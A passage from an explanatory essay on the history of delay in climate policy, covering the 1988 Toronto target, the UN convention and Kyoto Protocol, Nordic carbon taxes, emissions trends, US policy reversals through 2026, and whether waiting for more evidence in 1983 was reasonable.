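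The 20 percent target was not a scientific result, since the delegates themselves estimated that emissions would have to fall by more than 50 percent to keep carbon dioxide in the air from rising. The Bellagio workshop had found that cuts of up to 66 percent might be necessary. People involved disagree about where the 20 percent came from. Some told Franz that environmental groups had pushed it through, and others said it was a compromise between 60 percent and almost nothing. In a third account, it came from the energy working group, which calculated that efficiency and new energy sources could each deliver 10 percent. This account best fits the wording of the statement, which divides the cut the same way. Franz thinks both the working group and the campaigners probably contributed.

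The statement did not bind any government. Canada sent it to the United Nations that September. *Letter dated 21 September 1988 from the Permanent Representative of Canada* (Fortier, 1988) announced a meeting of legal experts in Ottawa to discuss a convention.

### How attention rose and fell

On the evening of the hearing, NBC's news programme showed Hansen testifying, and the next evening it connected the greenhouse effect with the drought. Allan Mazur and Jinling Lee, who studied American news coverage of environmental issues, found that his testimony set off a "massive blaze" of reporting, visible in every measure they used. So many journalists went to Toronto that the organisers had to add press rooms. Within weeks, according to Columbia Magazine, members of Congress had sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide, and George H. W. Bush had promised to rally other countries against global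 warming if he became president. The sociologist Dunlap (2013), in *Climate Change Skepticism and Denial*, credits Hansen with helping turn a little-known issue into a widely recognised social problem.

According to data Franz cites, international coverage began to rise steeply in 1987 and 1988 and peaked in 1990. This timing helps test explanations, because the rise began before the American drought and continued after it ended.

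### Did the drought make the scare?

In 1992 the sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued that the summer heat made climate change a political issue in 1988. Scientists had made similar claims for years without alarming the public, but that summer people could feel the heat for themselves. Hansen's two hearings support this argument. He spoke to the same committee about the same danger in November 1987 and June 1988, and only the June hearing, held during the heat, became news. But Hansen also made a bolder claim in June, and Wirth did more to attract reporters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the weather from these other changes.

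Ungar's argument works less well outside the United States. The German Physical Society warned of a "climate catastrophe" in a report that reached the press in January 1986. German newspapers illustrated it with cracked earth and Cologne Cathedral standing in the North Sea, more than two years before the drought. His argument also leaves out why people connected the drought with greenhouse gases. Bad weather makes people want an explanation, but the one they hear depends on what scientists have been saying. After the severe winters of 1972 and 1973, the press had written about global cooling.

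Concern based on the weather was also easily undermined. Trenberth traced the drought to conditions in the Pacific, and in January 1989 government scientists reported that the United States had not warmed over the century. Newspapers then treated both findings as evidence against the greenhouse effect, although the country covers only a small part of the Earth and its temperatures are weak evidence of the global trend.

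In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs had described a more general pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. Experts worry about a problem for years while the public ignores it. A dramatic event then causes alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and lose interest, and another issue takes over. This pattern fits the long period of quiet expert concern about climate change and the fall in coverage after 1990. Downs also expected organisations founded during the alarm to outlast it. The IPCC did, although governments had decided to create it before the summer of 1988.

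Downs's cycle doesn't explain why the alarm came in 1988. It allows for a triggering event but cannot predict one, so it would have fitted equally well if the alarm had followed the Charney report in 1979. A fall in coverage does not show that people had learned the cost of solving the problem. They may have become used to the story or found other news more pressing.

Kingdon's own theory explains more of the timing. He argued that governments take up an issue when people recognise a problem, experts have a proposal ready, and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window. It may be brief, so people promoting a proposal need to be prepared for it.

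In June 1988 the heat and Hansen's testimony drew attention to the problem of climate change. Hansen thinks the presidential election helped him, because it distracted the officials who might have censored his testimony. Scientists at Villach and Bellagio had already worked on targets and a convention, and the Toronto conference had been scheduled for more than a year. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had shown that countries could agree to limit a pollutant. Without this earlier work, the drought would probably have received news coverage but not led to a target.

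A weakness of Kingdon's theory is that almost any political success looks like a window afterwards, and he gives no way to measure in advance whether one is open. He also developed the theory from American politics, where Congress and the president can pass a law. No body had similar power over the world's emissions, so international attention could grow without anyone being able to make a decision.

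Attention to a problem also doesn't determine how much a government will do about it. At the June hearing, Senator Pete Domenici asked whether the country could start with small steps such as better energy efficiency, and the witnesses who worked on policy seemed to agree. Hansen thought small steps made sense as part of a long-term plan, but he later wrote that politicians had used them as an excuse to avoid making one.

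## How long was the lag, and where did policy come sooner?

The Toronto conference called for a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. That year, the world's emissions from fossil fuels and cement were 35 percent higher than in 1988, according to yearly figures in the Global Carbon Project's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026). But Finland began taxing carbon only eighteen months after the conference. The lag between warning and policy ranges from 2 to 57 years, depending on the dates chosen.

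| Policy | Years since the 1965 advisers' report | Years since the Charney report (1979) | Years since Villach (1985) | Years since Hansen's testimony (1988) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's carbon tax, 1990 | 25 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| UN climate convention, 1992 | 27 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| Kyoto Protocol in force, 2005 | 40 | 26 | 20 | 17 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 50 | 36 | 30 | 27 |
| US Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | 57 | 43 | 37 | 34 |

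One way to choose a starting date is to match each policy with the request it answered. The 1965 advisers asked mainly for research, and governments paid for a good deal of it, including the national climate programme that Congress set up in 1978. The scientists at Villach asked governments to consider a convention if necessary, and countries adopted one seven years later. Toronto was the first of these meetings to ask for a particular cut in emissions, and the first binding international limits took effect 17 years after that. The case for starting in 1965 is that governments could have acted on the danger without waiting for scientists to propose a limit.

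The policies in the table also differ in kind, and a government can adopt any of them while its emissions keep rising. Finland's tax was binding and immediately made fuel more expensive. The UN convention was mostly a promise, while the Kyoto Protocol bound industrial countries to numerical limits. The Paris Agreement requires countries to publish targets and report on their progress, but each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The Inflation Reduction Act subsidised clean energy without limiting emissions.

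### How the convention lost its deadline

In November 1989, ministers from more than sixty countries met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. The Dutch hosts wanted industrial countries to stabilise their carbon dioxide emissions by 2000, a much weaker goal than Toronto's. The United States, Japan, Britain and the Soviet Union would not accept the date. The ministers agreed only that industrial countries should stabilise emissions as soon as possible, and noted that many of those countries thought they could do so by 2000.

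President George H. W. Bush's advisers disagreed about whether to make a commitment. William Reilly, who ran the EPA, favoured one, but John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, distrusted the climate models and opposed it.

The ministers at Noordwijk were drafting a declaration, which could not bind anyone, and countries would still have had to negotiate and ratify a treaty. *Losing Earth* (2018), by the journalist Nathaniel Rich, makes the meeting sound more decisive than it was by saying that the major powers came within a few signatures of endorsing a binding global framework. A date agreed in 1989 would have strengthened the position of those who wanted one in the treaty, but the governments that objected at Noordwijk could have objected again.

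Negotiations on a climate convention began in February 1991. The European Community had already agreed to return its emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and European governments wanted the treaty to bind all industrial countries to this goal. The Bush administration refused, and it was unclear whether Bush would attend the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, where leaders were due to sign the treaty. A few weeks before the summit, British and American officials worked out a compromise. One paragraph of the convention gives industrial countries the aim of returning emissions to their 1990 levels, and another mentions the end of the decade. Because the aim and the date are in separate paragraphs, the convention did not legally bind any country to reach the 1990 level by 2000.

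Countries adopted the convention in May 1992, and Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* notes that the United States was the first industrialised nation to ratify it. Removing the deadline had made ratification easier. But by 2000, American greenhouse gas emissions were about 14 percent above their 1990 level.

### The energy tax and the Kyoto Protocol

Bill Clinton, who succeeded Bush in 1993, tried to go further. That February he proposed a tax on the heat content of fuels, measured in British thermal units (BTU), mainly to reduce the budget deficit. The basic rate was 25.7 cents per million BTU, with an extra charge on oil. The tax was a poor substitute for a carbon tax, because it would have applied the same basic rate to coal and gas, although coal releases far more carbon for the same heat. It would also have covered nuclear and hydroelectric power.

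The House of Representatives passed the tax in May by 219 votes to 213. In the Senate, the Finance Committee had eleven Democrats and nine Republicans, so a single Democrat could block it by voting with the Republicans. David Boren, a Democrat from the oil state of Oklahoma, refused to support it. Congress settled for raising the tax on motor fuel by 4.3 cents a gallon. Many House Democrats had voted for an unpopular tax and gained nothing from it, which made a second attempt less attractive.

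In 1995, the countries in the UN convention agreed to negotiate binding limits for industrial countries only. Those countries had produced most past emissions, and under the convention they were supposed to act first. In July 1997, five months before the final talks in Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. It opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set limits for industrial countries without also giving developing countries commitments for the same period.

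The senators had a point about future emissions. China now produces 32 percent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*. But the Senate had in effect rejected the only kind of treaty the negotiators had a mandate to write. The vote did not clearly show what senators thought of climate policy as a whole, since some who wanted a treaty, including John Kerry, also voted for the resolution.

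The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, required industrial countries to cut emissions to an average of about 5 percent below their 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. The American target was 7 percent. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, where it needed a two-thirds majority. Clinton's successor, George W. Bush, rejected it in March 2001.

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrial countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Without the United States, which had produced 36.1 percent of those emissions, the other industrial countries accounted for 63.9 percent. Russia had produced 17.4 percent, and without it the total would have been only 46.5 percent, so Russia could block the treaty by itself. Russia ratified in November 2004,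 after the European Union had agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after countries had agreed the text.

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, found that all 36 countries that took full part met their targets. Nine of them needed emission credits from other countries to do so. Much of the overall reduction came from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc, which mostly happened before the protocol was written.

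### Why the Nordic countries acted sooner

Finland introduced the world's first carbon tax in January 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in January 1991. Several conditions made this easier than in the United States. All three countries already taxed fuel heavily, so they could add a charge for carbon without setting up a new system. Norway got nearly all its electricity from hydropower, and Sweden got most of its electricity from hydropower and nuclear plants, so a tax on coal and oil would affect fewer power stations and raise household electricity bills less.

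Sweden also needed the carbon tax to replace some of the revenue it was losing by sharply cutting income tax in a large tax reform. The government halved its existing energy tax on fuels at the same time, which reduced the immediate increase in cost.

Politics also helped. The Swedish parliament decided in 1988 that carbon dioxide emissions should not rise, and the Green Party won its first seats there that September. Norway, where Brundtland was prime minister, adopted a goal in 1989 of stabilising emissions by 2000. National parliaments could also act alone, whereas the joint energy and carbon tax that the European Commission proposed in 1992 needed every member state's agreement, and the plan failed.

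The Nordic governments also avoided much of the opposition by keeping the tax low or exempting the firms it would hurt most:

- Finland began with a rate of about €1.12 per tonne of carbon dioxide, which adds roughly a quarter of a cent to a litre of petrol. From 1997, it exempted fuels burned to generate electricity and taxed the use of electricity instead.
- Sweden began at 250 kronor per tonne, or about 0.58 kronor per litre of petrol. It exempted fuels for electricity, and in 1993 it cut the rate for manufacturers to a quarter of the standard one because they competed with foreign firms that paid no such tax. It raised the standard rate to about 1,200 kronor by 2021 and ended the discount for industry in 2018.
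- Norway taxed petrol, heating oil and offshore oil and gas production, but exempted industries such as metals and cement, as well as fishing.

Sweden's transport sector is a good test of the carbon tax because drivers paid the full rate. In *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions* (2019), the economist Julius Andersson compared Sweden with other wealthy countries, weighted so that their average transport emissions matched Sweden's before the tax. He used their average after the tax began to estimate what Sweden would have emitted without it. From 1990 to 2005, Swedish transport emissions were about 11 percent lower than this estimate in an average year. Andersson attributed about 6 percentage points to the carbon tax and the rest to value-added tax, which Sweden had extended to motor fuel in 1990.

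The effect was smaller where exemptions were broad. In *Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Norway*, Bruvoll and Larsen (2004) used an economic model to estimate that the carbon tax had reduced Norwegian emissions by only about 2 percent during the 1990s, while total emissions rose. But the operators of the Sleipner gas field have injected about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year under the North Sea since 1996, partly to avoid the tax.

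Lin and Li (2011), in *The Effect of Carbon Tax on Per Capita CO2 Emissions*, compared several European countries and found that the tax had a statistically significant effect only in Finland. The size of the tax does not easily explain this, because Finland's started much lower than Sweden's. The effect of a tax can be hard to separate from other economic changes when comparing whole countries, so Andersson's result for transport is more reliable, though it covers only one sector.

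These taxes show that governments could pass a binding rule within two or three years of the 1988 alarm. They are much weaker evidence that governments could have made deep cuts in emissions that quickly. The three countries together produced less than 1 percent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide in 1990, and their taxes mostly spared the industries that would have found it hardest to change.

### Have emissions fallen?

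Fossil fuels and cement released 19.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1979 and 22.7 billion in 1990. In 2025 they released 38.4 billion, according to the latest Global Carbon Budget, as cited in Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026). The projection for 2026 is 38.2 billion, nearly twice the 1979 level. The recent figures, unlike the older ones, subtract the carbon dioxide that cement reabsorbs, so the real increase is slightly larger.

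The Global Carbon Project's earlier edition has a complete yearly series of fossil carbon dioxide emissions from 1850 to 2024, and 58 percent of the total came in 1990 or later. Adding up the emissions after each warning gives another measure of the lag.

| Warning | Emissions that year (billion tonnes) | Share of 1850–2024 emissions released in later years |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 advisers' report | 11.3 | 81 percent |
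| Charney report, 1979 | 19.5 | 69 percent |
| Villach, 1985 | 20.1 | 62 percent |
| Hansen's testimony, 1988 | 21.9 | 59 percent |

The choice of date matters less when the lag is measured in emissions rather than years. Even after the latest of these warnings, people released more fossil carbon dioxide than they had between 1850 and that warning.

The expected fall of 0.4 percent in 2026 is too small to show that fossil-fuel emissions have peaked. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent, and attributes the decline largely to a drop in oil use after the conflict with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. Emissions also fell by 4 percent between 1979 and 1982, after oil prices had soared, and by 5 percent in the pandemic year of 2020, but rose to new records both times. Total emissions in 2026, including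 those from deforestation and other land use, are likely to be a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

The longer trends are more encouraging. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3 percent a year from 2016 to 2025, down from 1.7 percent a year in the previous decade. Fossil emissions per person were only 11 percent higher in 2024 than in 1990, and slightly lower than in 2012. The Global Carbon Project estimates that solar, wind and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. But emissions have to fall to stop carbon dioxide from building up. At the current rate, the remaining allowance for keeping warming to 1.5 °C will run out in less than four years.

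### How the United States reversed its policies

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was the largest climate law the United States had passed, with an estimated $370 billion for energy and climate, much of it in tax credits. A new Congress repealed much of it in a law that President Donald Trump signed in July 2025. The credits for electric cars ended that September, and those for home energy improvements ended at the end of the year. To qualify for credits, new wind and solar projects generally had to start construction by 4 July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power, batteries and carbon capture survived, with new restrictions.

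Federal regulation has been even less stable. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases. Two years later the EPA formally concluded that these gases threaten public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for limiting them. Mondaq's *Power Plants See Fewer Emissions Regulations As EPA Repeals Greenhouse Gas Limits* reports that Barack Obama's administration issued rules for power stations in 2015, Trump's replaced them with milder ones in 2019, and Joe Biden's introduced stricter ones in 2024. Courts or later administrations stopped each set before any existing power station had to comply.

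In February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding. Young people challenging the repeal asked a federal appeals court to suspend it while their case continued, but the court refused on 5 October (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*). The EPA also withdrew most of the 2024 power station rules, effective 16 November. Some limits for new plants remain, but the agency has proposed repealing those too (National Law Review, 2026, *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules*).

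American membership of the Paris Agreement has changed with the president. Folha de Pernambuco's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* reports that the United States joined in 2016, left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. No other country has left.

Trump is also taking the United States out of the 1992 convention. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations treaty notice *United States of America* (2026). *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty* (Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, 2026) says it is legally unclear whether a president can do this alone, because the Senate approved the treaty. Leaving would make it harder to rejoin the Paris Agreement, which is open only to members of the convention.

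Democrats made gains in the US congressional elections of November 2026, and some of their lawmakers went to that month's UN climate talks in Turkey to promise that the United States would return. The US government sent no delegation. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (2026) points out that Trump can still veto any climate law the new Congress passes. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, acknowledged at the talks that her party had already assured other countries that Trump's first term was an "aberration".

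## Was waiting for more evidence reasonable at the time?

A fair test of the 1983 advice to wait uses only what Nierenberg's committee could have known at the time. The advice now looks like a mistake because people have released most of their fossil carbon dioxide since scientists first warned about it, but the committee could not know how much fuel the world would burn or how slowly governments would act. In a 2007 email to Oreskes that Nierenberg and colleagues quote, John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, complained that she was judging the report by "the received wisdom of 2007".

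### The case for waiting

The best case for waiting in 1983 had four parts. Scientists had not detected warming from carbon dioxide in the temperature record. They could not predict how rainfall or farming would change in any particular country. Replacing coal and oil quickly would have been very expensive, and research might produce cheaper substitutes. Scientists also expected to learn more, so governments could make a better decision later.

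The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had already shown in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that people who expect to learn more should be more reluctant to do something they can't undo. With carbon dioxide, this argument applies both to acting early and to waiting. A government can't recover the money it spends on closing coal plants early, and it can't easily remove the gas once people have released it.

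An invented example shows how the two risks compare. Suppose warming will cause $300 billion of damage if the danger is real and none if it isn't, and a $60 billion programme would prevent all of it. If the chance that the danger is real is one in four, a government that waits to find out will spend an average of $15 billion on the programme. That is $45 billion less than acting immediately, so waiting is worthwhile unless it makes more than 60 percent of the damage unavoidable. If the chance is three in four, waiting saves an average of $15 billion, and is worthwhile only if less than about 7 percent of the damage becomes unavoidable.

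The case for waiting was strongest for people who doubted the danger. The committee expected substantial warming but was much less sure how harmful it would be.

### The missing signal

In the National Academy of Sciences report, Gunter Weller's panel tried to detect warming from carbon dioxide and found that the 1970s had been about 0.5 °C warmer than the 1880s. When researchers allowed for volcanoes and changes in the sun, a trend that matched carbon dioxide became clearer. But they had to infer much of the volcanic and solar history from indirect evidence, and different explanations fitted the temperature record about equally well. The panel considered such studies no more than suggestive.

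The panel had good reason to be careful. In early 1961 Callendar argued that recent warming was compatible with his carbon dioxide theory. Later that year, J. Murray Mitchell presented evidence that the world had been cooling during the 1950s. According to the panel's chapter, Callendar would have made his case more forcefully if he had had the climate models of the 1980s, and scientists might then have claimed detection just before Mitchell's results contradicted them.

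However, the lack of a clear signal was weak evidence against the danger, because the ocean delays warming at the surface. Smagorinsky's panel, in a summary reprinted in the National Academy of Sciences report, estimated how long the air and ocean together would take to complete about 63 percent of their response to a sudden, lasting change (the time constant). The estimate was 2 to 3 years if only the ocean's surface layer adjusted with the air, and 20 to 30 years if the top 500 metres did.

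The simplest model treats the upper ocean as a single box of water. If the extra heating from greenhouse gases grows steadily from zero, the share of the equilibrium warming that has appeared after t years is:

1 − (τ/t)(1 − e^(−t/τ))

τ is the time constant, and equilibrium warming is the warming that the gases in the air at that moment would eventually cause. After 30 years of rising heating, a time constant of 30 years means that 1 − (1 − 0.37), or 37 percent, of the equilibrium warming has occurred. With a time constant of 2.5 years, the share is 92 percent.

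By 1983, carbon dioxide had risen from 300 to 340 ppm, which has 18 percent of the effect of a doubling. With a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, that rise would eventually warm the world by about 0.5 °C. It had taken longer than 30 years, so perhaps half of the warming, less than 0.3 °C, would already have appeared. The world had warmed by more than that before 1940, for reasons scientists could not fully explain, so even if Charney's estimate was exactly right, Weller's panel would probably have found no clear signal.

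Temperature measurements were also a slow way to learn how sensitive the climate was. In the box model, a climate that is twice as sensitive also takes twice as long to respond. After 30 years it would show only 21 percent of its equilibrium warming, so the observable warming would be 16 percent greater than in the less sensitive climate. Hansen's group published a similar finding in *Science* in 1985, too late for Nierenberg's committee, but it follows from equations that climate scientists were already using.

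The 37 percent figure can mislead because it assumes that carbon dioxide stays at its current level while the ocean continues to warm. If people stop emitting, the ocean and plants keep absorbing the gas, and its level in the air falls. *Is There Warming in the Pipeline?* (MacDougall et al., 2020) compared 18 models and found that 50 years after carbon dioxide emissions stopped, the temperature had changed by between −0.36 and +0.29 °C, averaging close to zero. The remaining 63 percent is therefore mostly avoidable in principle.

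According to this later work, the larger harm from waiting came from the carbon dioxide that accumulated. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45 °C, whether people release it quickly or slowly. In the early 1980s, the CO2 Newsletter had similarly argued that people should worry about the total amount released and spend less effort predicting the rate.

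### Local effects and the cost of substitutes

Nobody could forecast the climate of a particular region, and Charney's group expected differences between regions to be at least as large as the average warming. A government therefore couldn't compare its own losses from warming with the cost of burning less coal.

But the same ignorance weakened the case for the main alternative, adaptation. An engineer who doesn't know whether a valley will become wetter or drier can't design the right dam for it. Uncertainty about local effects was a reason to doubt any precise calculation of costs and benefits, but it gave little support to either choice.

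The argument about substitutes was much stronger against drastic measures. Even the EPA, with its more alarming forecast, thought a ban on coal was politically impossible. Nuclear power was in trouble, and solar power was far too expensive to replace coal. Revelle told a workshop in 1982 that burning all the recoverable oil and gas would not double atmospheric carbon dioxide, and that only coal could. Most of the world's coal was still unburned, so there seemed to be time.

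But utilities were already making decisions that would last for decades. The CO2 Newsletter reported that very high interest rates were a major reason they were cancelling nuclear plants and building coal plants instead. A new coal plant can run for forty years, so a government that waited ten years for better evidence would also have to deal with the plants companies had built in the meantime.

Some cheaper measures were available too. World emissions fell by 4 percent between 1979 and 1982, after oil prices soared, which showed that people used less fuel when it cost more. In *Climate Change and Society*, Kellogg and Schware described ways of making farming and other activities less vulnerable to the climate, many of which could be useful immediately. Governments could have adopted such measures without being certain about warming, although the measures would not have stopped it.

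### Could scientists learn fast enough?

In 1980, Schelling's panel believed that people could learn faster than the problem developed. Over the next three years, new forecasts of carbon dioxide and sea level made the problem look less urgent, which gave the panel's members some reason for confidence.

Smagorinsky's review, though, had left the range for climate sensitivity unchanged at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. His panel warned that success in understanding the ocean was "unlikely to come quickly". Weller's panel thought it might take "an extended period" to confirm the warming well enough to narrow the range, and it expected researchers to keep reaching different conclusions from the same data. It left for later study the question of when the temperature record would be long enough to help policymakers. *Changing Climate* included all of this, so readers in 1983 could see that waiting might not settle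 the most important question for decades.

The committee also had to assume that the problem would develop gradually. In 1977, *Overview and Recommendations* had allowed for either a gradual change or a "comparatively abrupt transition to a new climatic regime". The 1977 panel thought people might have to reverse the growth in fossil fuel use if further research supported its findings. It did not say how much support would be enough, which makes it hard to know when to stop waiting.

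Nordhaus and Yohe had argued in *Changing Climate* that governments should weigh all the possible outcomes along with their odds. The high outcomes matter more if damage grows faster than temperature. For example, if damage rises with the square of the warming, and 1.5, 3 and 4.5 °C are equally likely, the average damage is 17 percent higher than the damage at 3 °C, even though the average warming is also 3 °C. Uncertainty about climate sensitivity was therefore a reason to do somewhat more.

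### What is future damage worth today?

Most of the expected harm was fifty or a hundred years away. Economists compare such harm with present costs by using a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down future costs and benefits. Damage of D dollars in t years has a present value of D/(1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. For damage of $1 trillion in 100 years:

| Discount rate | Value today |
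|---|---|
| 1.4 percent | $249 billion |
| 5 percent | $7.6 billion |

At the higher rate, even $8 billion is too much to spend now to prevent the damage. At the lower rate, a government could justify spending about 33 times as much.

The choice between such rates was the centre of a dispute between two economists in 2006 and 2007. Nicholas Stern, in *The Economics of Climate Change* (2006), a review for the British government, recommended large and immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus, in *A Review of the Stern Review* (2007), argued for modest cuts at first and deeper ones later. Both used a formula that the mathematician Frank Ramsey had developed in 1928:

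r = δ + ηg

In this formula, δ is how much less people's well-being counts simply because they live later, g is the growth in consumption per person, and η measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to someone who is richer. Stern set δ at 0.1 percent, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and η at 1. With growth of 1.3 percent, his discount rate was 1.4 percent. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5 percent and η at 2, which gives 5.5 percent if consumption grows by 2 percent a year.

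In these figures, only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates come from disagreement about whether future generations matter as much as present ones, though people often describe the dispute that way. The rest comes from how rich the two men expected future people to be, and how much less they thought an extra dollar would matter to richer people.

Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should match what people earn on other investments. At 5 percent, $7.6 billion grows to $1 trillion in a century. By this reasoning, future people would be better off if we invested $249 billion for them than if we spent it on preventing $1 trillion of damage. Stern's side can reply that no government is likely to keep such a fund for them, and that money may not make up for a flooded country or a lost ecosystem. Market returns also reflect the choices of people alive now, who don't bear the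 damage.

When Nordhaus put Stern's discounting into his own model, the recommended carbon tax for 2015 was about ten times as high.

The disagreement came long after 1983, but the ethical question was much older. Ramsey had called it "ethically indefensible" to value people's well-being less because they live later. Even a high discount rate did not justify doing nothing. Nordhaus calculated in *Economic Growth and Climate* (1977) that the cheapest way to keep carbon dioxide below a chosen limit was to start with a very low carbon tax and raise it steeply over time.

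The committee was right to reject an immediate end to coal use, given the evidence available in 1983. Its case for recommending no near-term change in fuel use at all was much weaker, because a low carbon tax or more energy conservation would have cost little and given the country experience with policies it might need later.

### How the IPCC came to detect human influence

In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC found that the world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6 °C over the past century. This was broadly what the models predicted, but it was also about as large as natural variation. The panel thought unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was "not likely for a decade or more".

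It reached a firmer conclusion only five years later. Scientists had begun to include sulphate aerosols in their models, which helped explain why the world had warmed less than greenhouse gases alone would suggest. They also compared the geographical pattern of warming with the patterns their models produced. Greenhouse gases, aerosols and the sun warm or cool different parts of the atmosphere, so a match in the pattern is better evidence of a cause than a match in the average temperature.

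Governments argued over how to describe this result at a meeting in Madrid in November 1995. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, suggested the word "discernible", and they agreed that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". The summary still warned that the signal was only emerging from natural variability. Later reports were more certain:

| IPCC report | Conclusion about human influence |
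|---|---|
| 1990 | Clear detection unlikely for a decade or more |
| 1995 | "Discernible" on the balance of evidence |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years |
| 2007 | Very likely, a chance of more than 90 percent |
| 2013 | Extremely likely that people caused more than half of the warming since 1951 |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that people have warmed the climate |

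Between 1983 and the 1995 finding, the world released roughly 250 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide, which adds a little over 0.1 °C of lasting warming by the IPCC's 2021 estimate. No policy could have prevented all of those emissions, so waiting those twelve years directly caused less warming than that. The indirect effect is harder to estimate, because people kept using the coal plants, roads and suburbs they built during that time.

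### Did scientists understate the danger?

If scientists are generally too cautious, governments that wait for them to be sure will wait too long. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues made this argument in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013). They reviewed studies that compared forecasts with later observations, and found that scientists had underestimated several changes, including sea-level rise and the loss of Arctic sea ice. In 2007, for example, the IPCC excluded possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow from its main sea-level forecast because it could not model them well.

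The four researchers suggested that scientists value restraint and scepticism, and worry that a false alarm would hurt their reputation more than a missed danger would. A story Stephen Schneider told in 1976, reprinted in the CO2 Newsletter, fits this description. A respected climate modeller often objected to using estimates of human effects on the climate, including his own, to influence policy, because he thought scientists knew too little. Schneider and others at the same meeting had the same evidence but disagreed with him about how much was enough.

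There are good objections to the argument. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that scientists sometimes overestimate changes as well, and the balance depends on which forecasts one counts. Hansen's 1988 forecast was too warm. So was the IPCC's 1990 forecast of 0.3 °C per decade, partly because greenhouse gases increased more slowly than the IPCC had assumed. In 2007 the IPCC wrongly reported that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. A forecast that turns out too low also doesn't show that the forecasters were timid, since they may have lacked a good model.

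*Changing Climate* is also a mixed case. It rated low climate sensitivity as more probable, which was too reassuring. But Nierenberg and colleagues note that its forecast of 70 cm of sea-level rise was higher than the IPCC's in 2007. The evidence for understatement is strongest for ice, where scientists knew their models left out something important, and much weaker for average temperature.

### Did more certainty bring more action?

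Many scientists and politicians assumed that governments would act once researchers settled the facts. Even in the early 1980s, the CO2 Newsletter complained that the more people learned about the problem, "the less we seem to do about it". Finland, Norway and Sweden began taxing carbon before the IPCC detected human influence. Countries adopted the climate convention in 1992, and in April 1995, seven months before the Madrid meeting, they agreed to negotiate binding limits. The US Senate opposed a treaty of that kind in 1997, after the IPCC announced its finding.

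In *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004), Daniel Sarewitz argued that more research can prolong a political dispute. Nature is complicated enough for different disciplines to produce sound but conflicting findings, and each side can choose those that support what it already wants. Arguing about the science also lets people avoid stating the values and interests that divide them. Sarewitz concluded that politicians usually have to settle the conflict over values before science can help much.

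In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished situations by how far people share goals. If a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, so information about its path is enough to decide what to do. In a dispute over abortion, no amount of biology will produce agreement. He thought climate policy had much in common with the abortion dispute, although people often treated it like the tornado. In *Why We Disagree About Climate Change* (2009), the geographer Mike Hulme traced the disagreement to different beliefs about risk, justice, economic growth and the role of government.

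The history of the assessments supports much of this critique. In 1983 the EPA and Nierenberg's committee gave similar advice despite making different forecasts. In 1985 the scientists at Villach gave different advice from earlier panels, though they used almost the same estimates. American opinion also remained divided as the science became clearer. Time cites a 2018 Gallup poll in which 45 percent of Americans, and 18 percent of Republicans, expected global warming to pose a serious threat in their lifetime.

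But clearer findings did influence some decisions. In July 1996, Timothy Wirth, the former senator who had organised Hansen's hearing, cited the IPCC's new report when he announced at UN talks in Geneva that the United States would support binding targets. In 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut emissions by 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, relying partly on IPCC findings. The government had accepted those findings, so it could not easily dispute them in court.

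Such cases suggest that scientific findings have the most effect where a law, court or agreement already requires someone to act on them. In another example, the EPA's 2009 endangerment finding relied partly on the IPCC's work, and the Clean Air Act then required the agency to limit greenhouse gases from cars. But the agency repealed the finding in 2026, when the evidence that people were warming the climate was stronger than ever.

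## How much delay did the fossil-fuel industry cause?

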